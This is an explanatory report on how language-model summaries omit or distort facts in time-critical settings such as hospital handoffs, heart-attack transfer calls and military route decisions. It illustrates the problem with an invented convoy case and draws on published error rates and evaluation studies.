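# Omission and Distortion in Machine Summaries Used for Urgent Operational Decisions

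## Machine summaries and decisions that cannot wait

A machine summary is a short text that software writes from longer material, such as a patient's notes, a night's patrol reports or a recorded phone call. The software is now usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hospitals, armies and intelligence agencies use machine summaries because their people have more to read than they have time for. This is often harmless, because a reader with enough time can open the original documents whenever a summary looks thin. But some readers must act within minutes, so they rely on the summary and open the documents afterwards, if at all.

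In a hypothetical case, a convoy commander has ten minutes to choose a route because a unit up the road is running out of ammunition. Sixty reports have come in overnight from patrols, engineers, drone crews and neighbouring units, and a language model has condensed them into six lines. An engineer team reported that the bridge on the shortest route is closed to heavy vehicles. The convoy includes heavy trucks, but the summary does not mention the bridge.

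If the sixty reports average 100 words, reading them all at 240 words a minute takes 25 minutes. A commander who spent all ten minutes reading would get through 24 of them and, without knowing which ones mattered, would have a 40 percent chance of reaching the one about the bridge. The summary, at about 90 words, takes less than half a minute to read. A decision is time-critical in this sense when delay would do harm and reading the sources would take longer than the time left.

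### How a language model writes a summary

To write a summary, a language model takes in the source and an instruction ("summarize these reports for a convoy commander"), computes which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this with the lengthened text until the summary ends. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) points out that, strictly speaking, developers train these models to predict the next word. Agencies that use them for other work are relying on abilities beyond that task. The basic procedure does not include listing the facts in the source and checking each one against the finished summary, though a designer can add that step.

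An extractive summary copies sentences from the source unchanged, while an abstractive summary restates the source in new sentences. Language models mostly write abstractive summaries unless asked to quote. An extractive summary of the sixty reports might copy the engineers' sentence about the bridge. It cannot misstate that sentence, but a copied sentence can still mislead without its context, as when "Route clear" appears without the next sentence, "as of midnight". An abstractive summary might merge the engineers' report with a patrol's and produce "route open with minor restrictions", which reads better but is wrong for a heavy truck. Either kind of summary can also omit the bridge.

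Some systems combine the two. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes one for heart-failure patients that first extracts the answers to a fixed set of questions about the disease, then rewrites them with links to the original notes. In a pilot, physicians who relied on these summaries often finished chart-review tasks faster without losing accuracy.

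### The terms

Researchers use several of the words below loosely, and some use them in conflicting ways. The examples all come from the invented convoy.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The reports, records, messages or recordings behind a summary | The sixty reports |
| Omission | A source fact that the reader's decision needs and the summary lacks | No line about the bridge |
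| Silent omission | An omission that nothing in the summary signals | Six smooth lines, with no note such as "engineer reports not included" |
| Distortion | A change of meaning in what the summary does report | A patrol's "possible ambush site" becomes "ambush site" |
| Hallucination | A statement that the source does not support; the most severe kind of distortion | "Engineers have repaired the bridge", when no report mentions repairs |
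| Faithfulness | The degree to which the source supports the statements in the summary | All six lines trace to reports that bear them out |
| Completeness | The degree to which the summary contains the source facts that the reader needs | Seven of the eight facts that the route choice needs |
| Salience | How much a source fact matters for the summary's purpose | The bridge closure: high for heavy trucks, close to nil for a helicopter crew |
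| Coverage | Whether a given source fact appears in the summary, in any wording | "Trucks can't cross the river there" covers the engineers' report |
| Compression ratio | The length of the source divided by the length of the summary | 6,000 words over 90, or about 67 |

Real cases do not always fit these categories neatly. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from physicians who tried a chart summarizer at UC San Diego Health. One physician noticed a plain omission, in which a summary did not mention a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, though one of the summarized notes listed it. Another reported that a cardiology note graded a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as severe, but the summary graded it as moderate. Kahl and colleagues classify this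 as a hallucination, but distortion is the more exact word because the note did contain a grade and the summary changed it. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, recorded clearer hallucinations, such as follow-up appointments with rheumatology and neurology when the original note mentioned neither.

Researchers also disagree about whether a hallucination has to be false. Ehud Reiter, who studies software that generates text, uses the word in *Dont ignore omissions!* (2026) for a text that states something untrue, though he concedes that there are complexities. A Vanderbilt University Medical Center team used a stricter test in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026) and counted anything that a listener could not verify in the recording of the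 call. One summary named hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, when the doctors on the call had mentioned only a confused patient and a history of cirrhosis. The raters marked this as a hallucination, although the inference may well have been right. The stricter test seems better for urgent work, because a reader with ten minutes cannot check whether a statement is true and needs to know whether somebody reported it or the software inferred it.

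### Faithful and still dangerous

Suppose that the report supports all six lines of the summary the commander reads, but the summary contains only seven of the eight facts needed to choose a route. The summary is wholly faithful, and its completeness of 87.5 percent seems high. But the missing fact is that the convoy cannot cross a bridge on the chosen route, so the convoy drives to the bridge anyway. The completeness score does not reflect the seriousness of this omission because it gives a fact about the bridge the same weight as one about the weather.

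How much an omission matters depends on the salience of what was left out, and salience depends on the reader. Reiter gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor that he feels hot all the time. If the summary of the consultation leaves this out, the next doctor may misdiagnose him. Reiter adds that nobody misses unimportant data and that including it can make a text less useful, so summaries should not simply include everything. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some of the omissions at San Diego arose because the tool used one fixed instruction for all its users, although emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things in the same chart. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) makes salience measurable by defining it as the probability that a clinician would include a given sentence's content in a summary of that admission. This definition is workable,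 but it measures what clinicians habitually write down, which may not be what the next decision depends on.

Reading the summary more carefully does not help much with an omission. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that a missing fact leaves no text to verify. If the summary had contained the false line about repairs, the commander could at least have asked which report it came from.

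Tests of faithfulness often ignore omissions by design. The rating rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a summary sentence as factually consistent even if it omits "one, some or all" of the specific details in the source document. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for an automated checker of clinical notes in production use, under which information that is in the transcript but missing from the note is not an error. This is defensible for measuring faithfulness alone, since it keeps two different faults out of one score. It becomes a problem when a hospital or a headquarters takes a high faithfulness score to mean that its people can safely act on the summary. Researchers have also focused more on hallucinations than on omissions. Reiter searched the papers of ACL 2025, a leading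 conference on language technology, and got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission".

### From source to decision

The case of the missing bridge involves a chain of source, summary, relay, reader and decision. The engineers' report is part of the source. The language model condenses it and fifty-nine other reports into the summary. An operations officer then pastes the six lines into a route briefing. This is a relay, meaning any step at which a person or a machine restates a report for the next reader. The commander reads the briefing and orders the convoy onto the road.

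An error can enter at any of these points. The engineers may be repeating what a patrol told them, which adds a relay before the summary. The operations officer may trim a line to fit a slide. The commander could trace a line back through its provenance, the record of its source and what happened to it on the way. In the invented case, a report number beside each line would be a start, but it would not help with a report that the summary left out. Readers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching for information themselves. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns commanders that the output of decision-support software can affect such biases, especially under stress.

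Heart-attack transfers between hospitals have much the same structure. According to the Vanderbilt team, about 61 percent of US hospitals cannot perform the emergency procedure that reopens a blocked coronary artery, so a doctor there has to phone a hospital that can. Patients who spend less time at the first hospital are more likely to survive. The cardiologist who accepts the patient by phone is often not the physician who treats the patient on arrival, and the two may never speak. The call is recorded, but the treating physician cannot readily access the recording.

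The Vanderbilt team had software transcribe 31 such calls from 2024 and had a language model summarize them. Resident physicians listened to the recordings and scored the summaries at 4.6 out of 5 on average. They found that some summaries listed a drug as given when the referring doctor had said only that it was being considered or was ready to give. More often, they noted missing details that they thought the receiving team could have used, such as laboratory results and relevant history. The scores deserve some caution because pairs of raters agreed only slightly and the team had picked calls that were rich in information. The study was a feasibility test, and no patient's care depended on the summaries.

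### Where machine summaries are in use

Hospital charts are the best-documented case. Lin and colleagues name three systems that summarize records at the point of care: a tool built into Epic's records software, ChatEHR at Stanford and Chart Hero at Penn Medicine. These systems are attractive because they could save time. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent over five minutes reviewing a single chart. Kahl's team evaluated Epic's tool before deployment, with ten physicians and a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models err. Of 147 written comments, 71 contained praise, 46 mentioned missing information and 5 mentioned hallucinations.

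Clinicians also leave information out of summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters scored the machine's summary above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases. In one of those 25, the clinician had made a significant omission.

Military staffs face a similar glut, and the convoy commander's problem is older than the software. A team of officers at the US Army War College, writing in War Room (2026), describes command posts that receive more data than people can make sense of. The team writes that staff officers under time pressure make arbitrary choices about what to include, and that commanders get polished-looking products that hide those choices. The team distrusts language models and proposes a system based on formal logic instead.

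Armed forces have tested language models for summarizing reports and drafting orders. Caballero and Jenkins report that a Pacific Air Forces team at a US Air Force hackathon built a prototype that summarizes incoming mission reports for commanders, which takes several people weeks to do by hand. In a brigade exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, staff used a tool to draft an operations order from a transcript of their spoken plan, according to the Modern War Institute. In another staff exercise, described in Small Wars Journal (2026), a model wrote intelligence and executive summaries that averaged 20 pages, when those of earlier years had rarely exceeded three. The participants considered the added depth a gain, but it might not help a commander who has ten minutes to read. They also fed the summaries back into the system for reference, so each one could become a source for later summaries.

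GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), though that number covers every kind of use.

The record goes back further in intelligence work. Caballero and Jenkins write that by mid-2024 thousands of analysts across all eighteen US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that produces annotated summaries of openly available material. Chinese practice is harder to establish. Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that China's military has likely procured generative AI for intelligence purposes, and describes Chinese tools that can reportedly write intelligence products. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* that Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser for US Army intelligence, said in November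 2026 that AI speeds up research and the querying of data but that automated analysis "doesn't exist today". Summarizing falls somewhere between research and analysis, because choosing which six lines a commander sees takes some of the judgment that Damchik reserves for people.

Emergency dispatch is at an earlier stage. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42 percent of US 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI of some kind. The 740 professionals who responded wanted it to start with routine tasks such as call transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, includes live transcription and call triage in its list of uses for such centers. Prepared, a company that makes software for 911 centers, advertises automated call summaries for call-takers and crews in the field.

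Researchers have also tried summaries at the next step, when paramedics phone ahead and the hospital must decide how large a trauma team to assemble. HospiMedica's *AI Analysis of EMS Calls Aids Pediatric Trauma Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study of 133 pediatric emergencies in which a language model removed content it classed as nonessential from the transcript of the paramedics' call, extracted details such as vital signs and signs of bleeding, and recommended a level of response. The physician could accept, change or override the recommendation, but based that decision on a transcript with the content already removed.

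## How summarizers leave out facts that matter

The engineers' report about the bridge can get lost at several points on its way to the convoy commander. The software may never pass it to the language model. The instruction may not cover that kind of information, or the summary may be too short to include it. Even if there is room, the model may include something else instead. A reader can't tell from the six-line summary which of these happened, although the remedies are quite different.

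### Before the model starts writing

A model can summarize only the text that the software gives it. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each model can take in only a limited number at a time. Kahl and colleagues sorted physicians' feedback on 147 chart summaries at UC San Diego and found 46 remarks about omissions and 27 about token limits. Token limits may also have caused some of the omissions, because a physician who finds a fact missing cannot easily tell whether the model left it out or never received the note containing it.

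The San Diego tool ran on a 2023 model, and input limits have risen a great deal since then. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests in which models find a planted sentence in inputs of millions of tokens. But cost is still a constraint, because providers charge by the token. According to Lin and colleagues, hospitals now track token spending as a budget line and drop AI tools that cost more than they are worth. Hospitals can easily save money by sending the model fewer notes.

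Somebody also has to choose which records the summarizer receives, and a better model would not recover facts missing from them. Lin and colleagues describe clinical notes as the main input to the chart summarizers now in use, so a summary may omit a result that nobody wrote into a note. In the convoy case, the engineers may have reported by voice, or filed their report at 05:10, after the software had collected its reports at 05:00.

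If the report does arrive, what the summary leaves out depends heavily on the instruction. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues told GPT-4 to write a discharge summary from an emergency physician's note and to add no information that was not in the note. They set no length and listed no required content, so the instruction guarded against hallucinations but not omissions. A checklist might have prevented many of the omissions. GPT-4 most often left out abnormal findings from the physical examination (13 cases), followed by imaging (8), treatment in the department (7) and symptoms (7). One summary did not mention a concern about a Tylenol overdose.

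*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a heart-failure system built around fixed questions, partly to avoid omissions. For the convoy, such a question might be "Which bridges on each route can carry our heaviest vehicle?" But this method misses any fact its designer didn't think to ask about.

### Choosing what fits

If each of the sixty reports contains five facts and six lines have room for twelve, the model must leave out 288 of 300 facts, or 96 percent. Most of these omissions do no harm, and clinicians leave out a great deal too. Lin and colleagues compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital admissions with clinicians' summaries of those admissions. The summaries directly stated the content of only 5.9 percent of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5 percent.

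A summary has room for only a few facts, so they need to be the important ones. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that flags likely errors in medical summaries, includes counts that give a rough measure of how often they are. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, summarized hospital stays. GPT-5 then labeled each source sentence as important or unimportant, using a clinician's own summary as the guide, and as present in or absent from the machine's summary. In a sample of 1,808 sentences, the model clearly favored important material, but it still left out 279 of the 574 important sentences (49 percent), compared with 1,065 of the 1,234 unimportant ones (86 percent). Two clinicians who labeled the same sample counted 264 and 259 omitted important sentences, so the result does not depend much on GPT-5's labels.

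### What the model treats as important

A language model writes what is likely to come next. Summaries of overnight military reports usually mention enemy contact, casualties and weather, so the model will probably include a line about each. They rarely mention the load limit of a bridge, but a line about it becomes more likely if the instruction says that the convoy includes heavy trucks. Without such details, the model produces a summary suited to a typical reader of these reports, whose needs may differ from the commander's.

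Models disagree about which facts matter. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues had two successive models from the same developer grade details from medical consultations by importance. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, two models from different developers reached 0.66. The second test used different details and different models, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that importance is poorly defined until somebody writes down what it means. They also suggest that a routine upgrade could change which facts a hospital's summaries contain without anyone deciding that it should.

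Models also don't agree well with clinicians about what belongs in a summary. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on clinicians' choices in past summaries, and it predicted which sentences belonged in a new one better than GPT-5-mini did when prompted directly.

A summary may also omit a fact because only one source reports it. Summaries normally give a text's main themes, and writers repeat main themes. In hospital records, however, much of the repetition is mere copying. Bedi and colleagues examined a private collection of 500 admissions and found that about 20 percent of the sentences repeated earlier content from the same admission. An old complaint may therefore appear in eight notes and a newly discovered allergy in only one. Likewise, if twenty patrols report a quiet road and one engineer team reports a closed bridge, most of the source text is about the quiet road. A commander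 would not discount the bridge report for that reason, since none of the patrols tried to drive a heavy truck over the bridge. The evidence for this cause is weaker than for the others, because Bedi and colleagues measured repetition in the records but not whether the summarizer was more likely to include repeated facts.

A fact's position in the input can also matter. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of a long input, and worse when it was in the middle. Those models are long out of date, and the task was answering questions, so the size of the effect in today's summaries is uncertain. A model's success at finding planted sentences doesn't settle the matter, because in those tests it is asked for the sentence, whereas nobody asks the summarizer about the bridge. In 2025, Fu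 and colleagues found that the position of the instructions can matter too. When they moved the instructions from before the documents to after them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on one task fell from 78.8 to 66.1 percent.

### Whether models can tell what is missing

Asking a model to compare the finished summary with the source and put back what is missing works less well than one might expect. In AbsenceBench, Fu and colleagues deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. They gave a model the complete and shortened versions and asked it to list the missing lines. The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its answers that were right.

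In a test of 14 models' ability to find deletions, the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 percent, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0. Inserted lines were far easier to find. On poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored close to 99.5 percent at finding lines the researchers had added, but 73.5, 30.2 and 32.8 percent, respectively, at finding deleted lines. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they would struggle to notice that a summary lacks a single vital fact.

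Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to others. Attention relies on keys, which are sets of numbers attached to the tokens in the text. A deleted line has no tokens in the shortened version, so it has no keys there to match. In line with this explanation, scores rose by 35.7 percent on average when the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing. A model can still find a deleted line by checking the shortened version for each line of the original, and models that reason at length before answering may do this. For the two models tested with and without such reasoning, it improved scores by only 7.9 percent and added about 8,000 tokens of text, more than the average input of 5,000. Generating that text may take longer than a commander with ten minutes is willing to wait.

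Newer models have replaced all of those tested in AbsenceBench, and a summary is harder to check than a poem with missing lines because it rewords what it keeps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from August 2026, tests something closer to the real task. It comes from Fox's team at Composo, a company that runs automated checkers of this kind. The team built 500 pairs of clinical notes. In 298 pairs, one note lacked a fact that the other contained, and in the rest, one note had an added or altered statement. A model read the transcript of the consultation and graded each note. Across eight versions of the checker, the model graded the worse note lower in 79 to 94 percent of the pairs with an addition or alteration. For omissions, the range was 50 to 63 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

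Fox and colleagues ran these checkers without any reasoning before the answer to save time and money. They repeated two of the eight with a model from Google's Gemini family, whose reasoning cannot be switched off. It scored 55 and 68 percent on omissions and over 95 percent on the rest. A summarizer that rereads its own draft is therefore much more likely to catch a false line about bridge repairs than to notice that the draft never mentions the bridge. Checkers detect more omissions when they first list the facts in the source and then look for each one, but they still miss most of them.

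### Measured rates

Published omission rates range from about 3 percent to over 60 percent. At the low end, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 ways of producing clinical notes, and clinicians checked the results sentence by sentence. In a recent live trial at Stanford, a tool gave doctors a line on why the patient had come to the hospital, an overview of the stay and a structured summary for each diagnosis (Stanford University, 2026). It wrote 1,274 summaries over ten weeks, and TechTarget reports that physicians gave safety feedback on 100 of them.

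| Study | Texts and model | What the rate counts | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Clinical notes from 18 test set-ups, published in May 2025 | Sentences | 3.45% | 1.47% |
| TechTarget on Stanford | Hospital-course summaries in live use, 2026 | Summaries in which a physician reported the error | 25% | 2% |
| Kahl and colleagues | Chart summaries by GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | Summaries on which a physician mentioned the error | 46 of 147 (31%) | 5 of 147 (3%) |
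| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency visits, GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | Summaries with at least one error | 47% | 42% |

Most of these errors would have done little damage. An emergency physician scored each error that Williams and colleagues found from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and the mean was 0.57. Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Only three errors scored 4 or more (potential for permanent harm), and two of these were omissions. One summary did not mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for a suspected stroke, and another left out a patient's measured eye pressure. At Stanford, physicians rated about 88 percent of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators then concluded that it posed no risk.

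The low averages may not apply to the sickest patients, because Williams and colleagues included only patients who went home from the emergency department. An average can also hide the few summaries that matter most. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, published in December 2024, compared machine-written and physician-written notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a hospital ward. The machine's notes averaged 4.00 out of 5 for completeness and the physicians' notes 4.16, but 12 of the 150 ratings of the machine's notes were as low as 2, against 3 of the 150 for the physicians' notes. A team may act on any one of these notes, so the fourfold difference in poor ratings is more informative than the small difference in means.

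Omissions outnumbered hallucinations by about nine to one at San Diego and twelve to one at Stanford, but only slightly in the study by Williams and colleagues. The difference was smaller there partly because the notes had names and other identifying details blacked out, and in 15 cases GPT-4 invented something to replace them. That would not happen with an ordinary chart. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. Omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors in those audits.

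### Why the rates differ so much

The 3.45 percent and 47 percent rates could describe the same system, because the first is per sentence and the second is per summary. If each sentence has an independent 3.45 percent chance of an omission, the chance of at least one in 18 sentences is 1 − 0.9655¹⁸, or 47 percent. The match is partly luck, because real omissions are not independent and the two studies used different texts. A commander who receives one summary needs to know the rate per summary, which can be high even when the rate per sentence is low.

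A rate per sentence also depends on which sentences are counted. Bedi and colleagues checked a sample of 826 sentences from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-5 labeled 183 of them as important and 27 as omissions. The omissions make up 3.3 percent of all the sentences, or 15 percent of the important ones. The lower rate is reassuring mainly because its denominator includes greetings and small talk.

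Measured omission rates also depend on who looks for the omissions. In the study by Williams and colleagues, two emergency physicians in training compared each section of the summary with the original note. At San Diego and Stanford, working physicians reported what they happened to notice. A physician who has not read the whole chart cannot report most of what is missing, so the true rates at those two hospitals were probably higher than the table suggests. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians review ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, 5.6 of the ten were confirmed by at least one clinician.

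Even careful reviewers disagree about which facts a summary needs. In the 826 sentences, two clinicians marked 27 and 31 omissions but agreed on only 21. A stricter definition counts more omissions, including in notes written by clinicians. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes with transcripts of the same consultations and checked whether each fact in the transcript was preserved. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy. The two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note, and more than half of those in the first were missing facts. By that standard, a machine could omit many facts and still do no worse than a clinician. Hallucination rates also vary widely, and *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reviews studies with rates from 1.47 to 61.6 percent.

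In the one direct comparison here, the better model reduced omissions much less than other errors. Williams and colleagues gave the same 100 notes to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The share of summaries with an inaccuracy fell from 36 percent with GPT-3.5-turbo to 10 percent with GPT-4, and the share with a hallucination fell from 64 to 42 percent, but the share with an omission fell only from 50 to 47 percent. GPT-4's omission rate was no higher even though its summaries were much shorter, with a median of 235 words against about 370 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Newer models have since replaced both, as well as Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the absolute rates in these studies should not be read as rates for a summarizer that a hospital or headquarters would buy today.

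### Omission and compression

If a lack of space causes omissions, they should become more frequent as the compression ratio rises. A study by Bedi and colleagues allows a rough test of this. They had Llama-3.3-70B summarize five kinds of medical text and measured length in sentences.

| Source | Mean sentences in source | Compression ratio | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 7.9 | 1.6 | 9.3% |
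| Conversations between doctors and patients | 52.0 | 1.8 | 11.4% |
| Records of a hospital stay | 115.3 | 6.7 | 48.6% |
| All notes from an admission (private collection) | 358.5 | 10.0 | 61.0% |
| Biomedical research articles | 169.3 | 12.9 | 43.5% |

The omission rate in Bedi and colleagues is almost certainly the share of important source sentences that the summary left out, though they describe it only as an error rate "per sentence". In their checked sample of hospital stays, 279 omissions among 574 important sentences is exactly 48.6 percent, while the same omissions would be 15.4 percent of all 1,808 sentences.

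As expected, the summaries generally lost more of the important sentences at higher ratios. They lost about a tenth at ratios below 2 and between 44 and 61 percent at ratios of roughly 7 to 13. The research articles are an exception within the upper group, with the highest ratio but a lower omission rate than either kind of hospital record. This may be because scientists state their main result several times in an article, which gives a summarizer several chances to pick it up, whereas a hospital record may contain a decisive test result only once.

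Something other than compression may explain these results. The sources with high compression ratios are also long, and ranking the five rows by source length alone gives nearly the right order, with only the hospital stays and the articles swapped. The texts differ in kind too, and in each case a single reference text determined which sentences counted as important. A better-controlled test would have one model summarize the same charts at several lengths.

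The convoy commander's summary has a compression ratio of about 67, measured in words, which is roughly five times the highest ratio in the table. Results from five sets of medical texts cannot establish its omission rate, but they are a good reason for a headquarters to test its summarizer at the length its commanders read, because a test on twenty-line summaries could make a six-line summary look much safer than it is.

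## How summaries change the meaning of what they keep

A report included in the commander's six-line summary can still mislead, because the model rewords what it keeps. Dropping two words can make a planned action read as a completed one. The invented reports below show the main kinds of distortion that might reach the convoy.

| Distortion | Report | Line in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Inference stated as an observation | "Burning truck at the crossroads, nobody near it" | "Ambush at the crossroads" |
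| Intended act reported as done | "Engineers ready to clear mines from the east road" | "Engineers cleared mines from the east road" |
| Wrong order or time | "Checkpoint shelled at 01:00, open again at 03:00" | "Checkpoint open, then shelled" |
| Dropped condition, negation or hedge | "Ford passable for trucks if the rain stops" | "Ford passable for trucks" |
| Narrow finding made general | "Two scout cars crossed the ford at 02:00" | "Vehicles can cross the ford" |
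| Conflicting reports merged | "Bridge intact" (drone crew); "one span down" (patrol) | "Bridge damaged but usable" |

A commander who sees only the right-hand column has no particular reason to doubt any of it.

### The heart-attack calls

Several of these distortions appeared in the Vanderbilt study of heart-attack transfers, *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*. OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper, transcribed the 31 calls, and the company's chatbot model, GPT-4o, summarized the uncorrected transcripts. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to give a general summary and then five specific items: medications administered, minutes since the chest pain started, findings from the heart tracing, laboratory results and vital signs. Two of seven residents rated each summary on eight qualities.

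The overall average was 4.6, with usefulness at 4.8, accuracy at 4.6, and thoroughness and freedom from hallucination lowest at 4.4 each. The residents' comments are more worrying. Besides missing details and drugs listed as given when they were only planned, the residents reported two summaries with events in the wrong order and seven with times that nobody on the call had stated. A summary with one wrong drug and everything else right may well score 4 for accuracy, even if the next doctor acts on that error.

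The two raters of a summary gave the same score in 62 percent of 248 comparisons, yet their kappa averaged only 0.19. This is partly because three quarters of all the scores were 5, so two raters would often match by chance, and kappa corrects for chance agreement. But the raters also disagreed substantively. In four of the five most disputed summaries, the same resident gave the lower average, commenting mostly on missing information that could change treatment, on mistaken times and on inferences. This resident may have been too strict, but the Vanderbilt team considers it possible that the others were too lenient, since they all knew the study's hypothesis and knew that software had written the summaries. For emergency use, the strict resident's comments are probably more useful than the average score.

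Some distortions may have entered the text before GPT-4o received it. In six transcripts that the team checked, Whisper got 70 of 4,865 words wrong, or 1.4 percent. That is a good result for medical speech over a telephone, but it is still about twelve wrong words per call. An error in "not" or a drug name matters far more than one in "okay", and the team did not analyze which words were wrong.

### Plans and guesses that become facts

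The wording of the instruction may have contributed to the drug errors. It had an item for medications administered but none for medications the doctor was about to give. If the doctor said that a blood thinner was ready, the model could list it under the only item about drugs or leave it for the general summary. An item for planned drugs might have helped, but the team tested only one instruction.

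The receiving physicians would have trouble catching this error. They will measure the patient's blood pressure again on arrival, so they may soon correct a wrong figure in the summary. But the Vanderbilt team points out that nothing else in the summary would reveal whether the patient had received the drug. Physicians who believe the summary may withhold a dose the patient needs.

Summaries of written sources can also change the meaning. Williams and colleagues found one that listed acetaminophen as given when a physician had ordered it but the patient never received it.

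Inferences are harder to judge because many of them are correct. When a patient was described as pale or sweating, GPT-4o wrote that the patient's circulation was unstable. The residents did not dispute such inferences, but the study's strict definition required them to mark these as hallucinations because nobody on the call had stated them. The Vanderbilt team therefore warns that the score of 4.4 for freedom from hallucination may make the summaries look worse than they were, and suggests that future studies score fabrications and valid inferences separately.

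That seems right for research, since a sound diagnosis and an invented drug dose are different faults with different remedies. For urgent work the stricter test is still safer, because some plausible inferences are wrong. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a machine summary of a simulated record described an increase in a patient's diabetes medication as "due to worsening control". This is a common reason for increasing a dose, but the clinician had raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the next blood test had not yet taken place. A doctor who believed the summary might think the disease was progressing.

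A summary can keep a useful inference by labeling it as an inference and giving the evidence. "Confused, history of cirrhosis; possibly hepatic encephalopathy" would give the receiving physician everything that GPT-4o's version did, plus enough information to question the diagnosis. Similarly, "Burning truck at the crossroads, cause unknown" lets the commander consider an ambush without taking it as fact.

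### Order and time

Time errors are common even when the source is written and the model has no deadline. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) presents a system that builds timelines from the records of mental health patients. Reviewers checked the timelines for 52 notes and found 608 time errors, and 50 of the notes had at least one. In 151 cases, the system gave the admission date to a medication that the patient was already taking before admission. A psychiatrist could mistake the old prescription for a new one and credit it with a change in the patient's condition. An automated checker missed nearly all errors of this type.

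For the transfer calls, the instruction was to give "the number of minutes since the chest pain started". To calculate this, a model has to subtract the time the pain began from the time of the call. If the referring doctor says only that the pain began after lunch, the transcript doesn't contain the answer, but the model is still required to give a number. The Vanderbilt team suggests asking instead for whatever the doctors said about when the symptoms started. "Pain began after lunch" is less precise than "90 minutes", but the doctor who reads it knows how much to rely on it.

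A summary can also report something that was true earlier as if it were still true. Williams and colleagues describe a note in which the plan at the change of shift was to wait for laboratory results and a psychiatric recommendation, but the final plan was that the patient could safely go home. GPT-4 gave the earlier plan as the final one. Both plans were in the note, so a checker that only looked for supporting text would have missed the error. In a night's worth of military reports, nearly every statement has a later version, so a line such as "route clear" is of little use without the time it was reported.

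### When a qualifier disappears

The shortest distortions remove a condition, a negation or a hedge (a word such as "may" or "appears" that makes a statement less certain). In one of the summaries that Williams and colleagues checked, GPT-4 reported a negative result as positive for an eye-movement test that helps doctors tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem. In another, it reported an abnormal pelvic scan as normal. Such inaccuracies had a mean potential for harm of 0.70 on the study's scale of 0 to 7, slightly above the mean for omissions, but there were only ten of them.

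A dropped qualifier is both an omission and a distortion. When a ford reported as "passable for trucks if the rain stops" becomes "passable for trucks", the summary omits a condition the commander needs and makes a claim the report did not. Automated checks can easily miss this. A check that looks for each source fact in the summary will find the ford there. A check that compares each summary line with the source will find the same words in the report, and may accept them if its rating rules allow missing details. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) avoids this problem with an evaluation checklist that includes a question on whether a summary overstates a conclusion by leaving out hedges. The summary still mentions the ford, unlike the missing bridge, so the commander can ask about it.

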